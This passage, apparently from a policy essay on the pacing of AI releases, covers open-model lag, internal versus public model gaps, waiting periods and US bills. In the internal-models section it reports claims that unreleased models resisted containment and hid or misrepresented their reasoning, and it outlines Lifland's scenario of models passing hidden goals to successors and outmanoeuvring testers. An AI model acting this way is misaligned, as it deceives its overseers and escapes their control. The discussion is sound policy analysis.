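Several organizations have measured how long open models take to match closed ones, and their results support Toner's claim that the time is short. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI, and the two government institutes ran their own tests.

| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Months behind closed models |
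| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed since 2025. Barry's figure for the newer GLM-5.3 suggests that it hasn't kept narrowing, though he and AISI used different tests. His result also raises some doubt about whether GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos Preview, because six to seven months before August 2026 was January or February, and Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until April. An open model could be as good at building attacks but worse at other parts of hacking, which would explain why Anthropic and Barry reached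 different conclusions.

Costs fell as well. AISI compared two models on tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released about five months later, cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. These are the costs of running a model. Toner wrote mainly about the cost of training one, but attackers also have to pay to run it.

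A lag of four to seven months is long enough for ordinary software repairs, but schools and legislatures would have to start preparing years before a model's release, relying on forecasts.

Toner acknowledges that her approach may not work. Progress might be so fast that several new threats arrive together, or a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is less confident that societies could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

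### No comparison group

These cases can't show how much staged release helps in general, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same software without it. Comparing Glasswing's partners with other organizations would be misleading, because Anthropic chose partners whose software was especially important. Companies like Apple and Google also had large security teams before they used Mythos, and would probably have fixed more flaws than a small supplier even without it.

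Anthropic could produce better evidence from its open-source scans. It can't scan and check every project at once, so some have to wait. If it put 2,000 similar projects in random order and reached the first half six months before the rest, researchers could compare the two halves. They could count the serious flaws still unfixed in each half when a comparable open model came out. Counting known attacks might show no difference, even with 2,000 projects, because such attacks are so rare.

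Most of these cases also concern hacking, where defenders are unusually well organized. They have long reported flaws privately and recorded them in a public catalogue, and software maintainers can send one patch to millions of computers. A school deciding how to teach writing and a young programmer who can't find a first job have nothing similar. GPT-2 is the main case outside hacking, and the detectors that researchers built with the extra time worked less well on text from its larger versions than on text from its smaller ones.

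Volunteers with all these advantages had fixed only about one reported flaw in eight, but less organized groups would not necessarily do worse against some other harms. Job losses, for example, depend on employers slowly reorganizing their work, which leaves people more time to respond.

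## Who controls the pace of AI releases

The argument for gradual release assumes that the company releasing a model controls the pace, and AI companies resemble central banks least in this respect. Only the Fed can set its policy rate. Anthropic could keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but it couldn't stop Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months later.

### What a central bank has and an AI company lacks

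Only the Fed can change its policy rate, so if it waits three months to raise the rate, no one else can raise it sooner. Foreign central banks can make a decision more expensive, as the European Central Bank did for the Swiss National Bank in 2015, but they can't make it for the Fed. An AI company that waits three months delays only its own model, and a rival may release a similar one sooner. The Fed can also reverse a rate rise, while a company can't recall model weights that others have copied.

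The Fed also has no financial reason to hurry. It sends its profits to the Treasury, and its officials earn the same salary whatever interest rate they choose. An AI company earns money from a release and may lose customers by waiting. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, but Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to investor pressure.

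Congress has given the Fed two main goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and government agencies publish figures on both every month. AI companies choose their own goals, and nobody publishes an equivalent of the inflation rate for AI risk. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' results on tests for this, but it is hard to tell whether a model is safe or has just learned to pass the tests.

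Outsiders also see little of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR a great deal of internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, because it wanted to withhold anything that could help other developers move faster. The Fed also waits five years to publish full transcripts of its meetings, but it has no competitor that could use them to get ahead.

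### How a delay turns small steps into a large one

An AI company that holds back a model usually keeps working on the next one, whereas the Fed doesn't build up a higher rate in private while it leaves its rate unchanged. Suppose a company's best model improves by 1 point a month, and after the second month it wants five extra months for safety work. The company can pause only its releases, or pause development as well.

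| Month | Public model with no pause | Best internal model if only releases pause | Public model if only releases pause | Public model if development pauses too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

If releases pause but development continues, the public gets six months of progress at once in month 8. A software company with early access could use the pause to fix its products, but a school that learns about AI from public models would learn nothing new from month 2 to month 8.

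The company could avoid the jump by releasing its backlog one model at a time, starting in month 8 with the model it finished in month 3. Each public step would then be small, but the public would always be five months behind the company's own staff. The company would also be selling old models while its rivals sold new ones, so it would be under pressure to skip ahead.

The internal-public gap also grows when progress speeds up:

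internal-public gap = progress per month × months of delay

At 1 point of progress a month, a five-month delay leaves the public 5 points behind, or 10 if AI doubles the speed of research.

The Fed's delay in raising interest rates in 2021 also led to larger increases later. But anyone could see inflation rising during that delay, while an AI company's internal progress is mostly hidden.

Counting Anthropic's internal models as well as its public ones raises the estimated speed of its progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models make this view hard to maintain.

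In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton compared Anthropic's best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The best public model trailed the best internal one by about 5 points on average on the company's own capability index. This average can hide a larger gap in one skill, such as hacking.

### Is a model safer inside the company?

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their best models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. These people said that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some people want to keep future models for internal use, perhaps with products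 built on them for fields such as science. Others want the companies to stop training new models.

These sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their claims about the tests. Their claims about how powerful the models are are easier to believe, since an unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had argued in the summer that keeping models inside a company could make things worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* explains his reasoning. A company uses one AI system to build a more capable one. If the first has goals its makers didn't intend, or secretly serves a few people, it may pass those goals or that loyalty on to the second. By the time anyone tests the second system before release, it may be able to hide its faults or outmanoeuvre the people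 who want to stop it. On this view, the dangerous decision is letting the first system do the research, and a check before public release comes too late.

A wide gap also leaves most people unaware of what is coming and concentrates power in the company with the best model. Lifland therefore recommends that companies and governments not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. He tentatively thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. He also worries that laws such as California's SB 53, which requires a risk report before a company releases an advanced model to the public, may delay releases while internal use continues.

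Lifland conceded that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. He found the effect over one to five years unclear, because public release also lets more defenders use the model. He thought the biggest drawback of releasing models might be that rivals can use them for their own research or train new models on their output. He also acknowledged that delaying release might be a first step toward delaying development, and called himself "far from confident" in his conclusion.

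His concession fits what happened with Mythos, since large software companies repaired many flaws while the public waited. His main argument concerns future systems that could take control from people, which nobody has experience with. The concession and the argument can both be right, because a delayed release helps a hospital that fears hackers next month but does nothing to stop a company from using a dangerous model to build a more dangerous one.

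In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that a company not be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research. He argues that a model too untrustworthy for the public is certainly too untrustworthy to build the next one. Brinton proposed something similar a week earlier, but without a fixed number of days.

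Patel expects the gap to grow if nothing is done. To release a model, a company has to build misuse filters, design an interface and deal with lawyers, none of which speeds up its research. The leading company may also expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model. If each release threatens more jobs, withholding models may also look politically safer. The rule he proposes would require a company to show its best model to everyone before using it for research.

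Patel also claims that before a model builds its successor, a company must solve every problem it would have to solve for a public release, and others too. That seems too strong. Millions of strangers can use a public model, and a few of them want help with a weapon, while a company can choose which employees use an internal one. A model could therefore be fairly safe with 200 vetted researchers but dangerous in public. The rule might also tempt a company to release a model before its safeguards were ready, because the 90 days wouldn't start until the release.

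Still, people who want to keep the best models internal need to explain why internal use is safe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility includes its own use of models.

### Amodei's waiting periods

Amodei wants to limit internal use without requiring public release. In a September 2026 essay on pacing, he proposed three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. The United States would seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

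In November Amodei added an outline for US legislation. It includes risk assessments, outside testing and the 60- to 90-day waiting period, which an agency could lengthen considerably. The government could also block both the public release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and those build theirs, without people taking part or understanding the process. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this.

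A waiting period needs a start date, which is hard to define for a model that keeps changing during training. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the forum user annawang (2026) suggests starting the period when a company sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed time, perhaps 10 days at first and eventually 90, the company could use that version only for safety tests. It could keep training the model in the meantime, since having to stop would give it a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

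Anthropic's own delays partly address Lifland's objection, because they affect more than public release. The company moved its next pretraining run from November to January and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times. But it has paused general releases too, and its research continues. If the pause on releases outlasts the other delays, the gap between the AI it has internally and the AI available to the public will probably grow.

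The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He also criticizes Amodei for accepting the longer wait only if competitors do the same. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

### How much time the delays would buy

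Häggström estimated the value of the 14-day wait with a simple sum. If there are six more generations of Claude before AI escapes human control, waiting 14 days each time gives 84 days. He called this optimistic, partly because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. In practice, researchers would go on working with the previous model, so each wait would cost roughly

time lost = length of wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new model)

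If a new model makes research 10 percent faster, a 14-day wait sets the company back only about 1.3 days, compared with 7 days if the model doubles the speed of research. These delays add up, because a model that arrives late also starts helping with the next one later.

Two analyses give fuller estimates using the AI Futures Project's simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median results for the training delay and for waiting periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay in reaching superintelligence.

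| Measure | Estimate by | What it delays | Length of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
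| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The training delay has so little effect because it holds up one run while other research continues. By January the researchers may have found better methods than they had in November, so the model loses less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates this delay.

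The figures for waiting periods depend on much stronger assumptions. Lifland's 14-day estimates apply only if the wait stays in force for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, and Anthropic has adopted that wait only as an experiment. He assumed the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he called generous. Gould and Bostock assumed research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

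The results for waiting periods are similar, but they come from the same simulation, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland describes his results as highly uncertain. Still, the results make it unlikely that these measures would gain as much time as Amodei hopes. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't provide that much time.

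The waits could still do some good beyond the delay. They give testers a chance to find problems before a model starts to influence its successors, and Lifland thinks companies would benefit from practising.

### Could a public body set the pace?

Members of the US Congress have put forward three proposals that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and one is still a discussion draft. The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

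| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement | Limits on the pace of development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | None directly |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release | Bounds on how fast capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, can grow |

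The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving a public body something like a central bank's policy rate. It would let CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, require a company to set limits on how fast its models improve and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. A licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act could have the effect Lifland fears if officials took months to approve a release while the company kept developing its next model.

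Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once. At the 2025 pace, the four leading companies would make about 24 major releases in those 18 months. The White House can move faster, and its new AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

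AI companies also try to influence the rules they will have to follow. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks later Amodei took a stronger position. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reported in July that the original FRONTIER Act was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

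A regulator with all these powers would still need a measure to guide its decisions. It could measure and limit how fast models improve on some index, but that index might not track danger, which would be its real concern. Several central banks had a similar problem in the late 1970s and 1980s, when they tried to control inflation by limiting the growth of the money supply. They gave this up when the link between the two proved unreliable. They could see from the inflation figures that the method wasn't working, but a regulator that limited the wrong index might not find out until something went badly wrong.

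A US regulator would also have little power over foreign developers. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the US lead over China allows. He wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

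Domestic rivals are a problem too if only some companies slow down. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that if the leading companies paused now, those behind them would catch up and take more risks. A careful company can take demanding precautions only while it has a lead. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says this didn't affect his views. His argument is stronger against a company stopping alone, as Häggström would like, than against a law that slows every American developer equally.

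The earlier estimates give a rough idea of how long such a law could delay American companies before Chinese developers caught up. Open Chinese models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If a 60-day wait held up American companies by 126 days, or about four months, it could use up much of that lead. But the lead in AI research may be different, and Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

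An agreement with China would ease this limit. So far, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't require either country to slow down.
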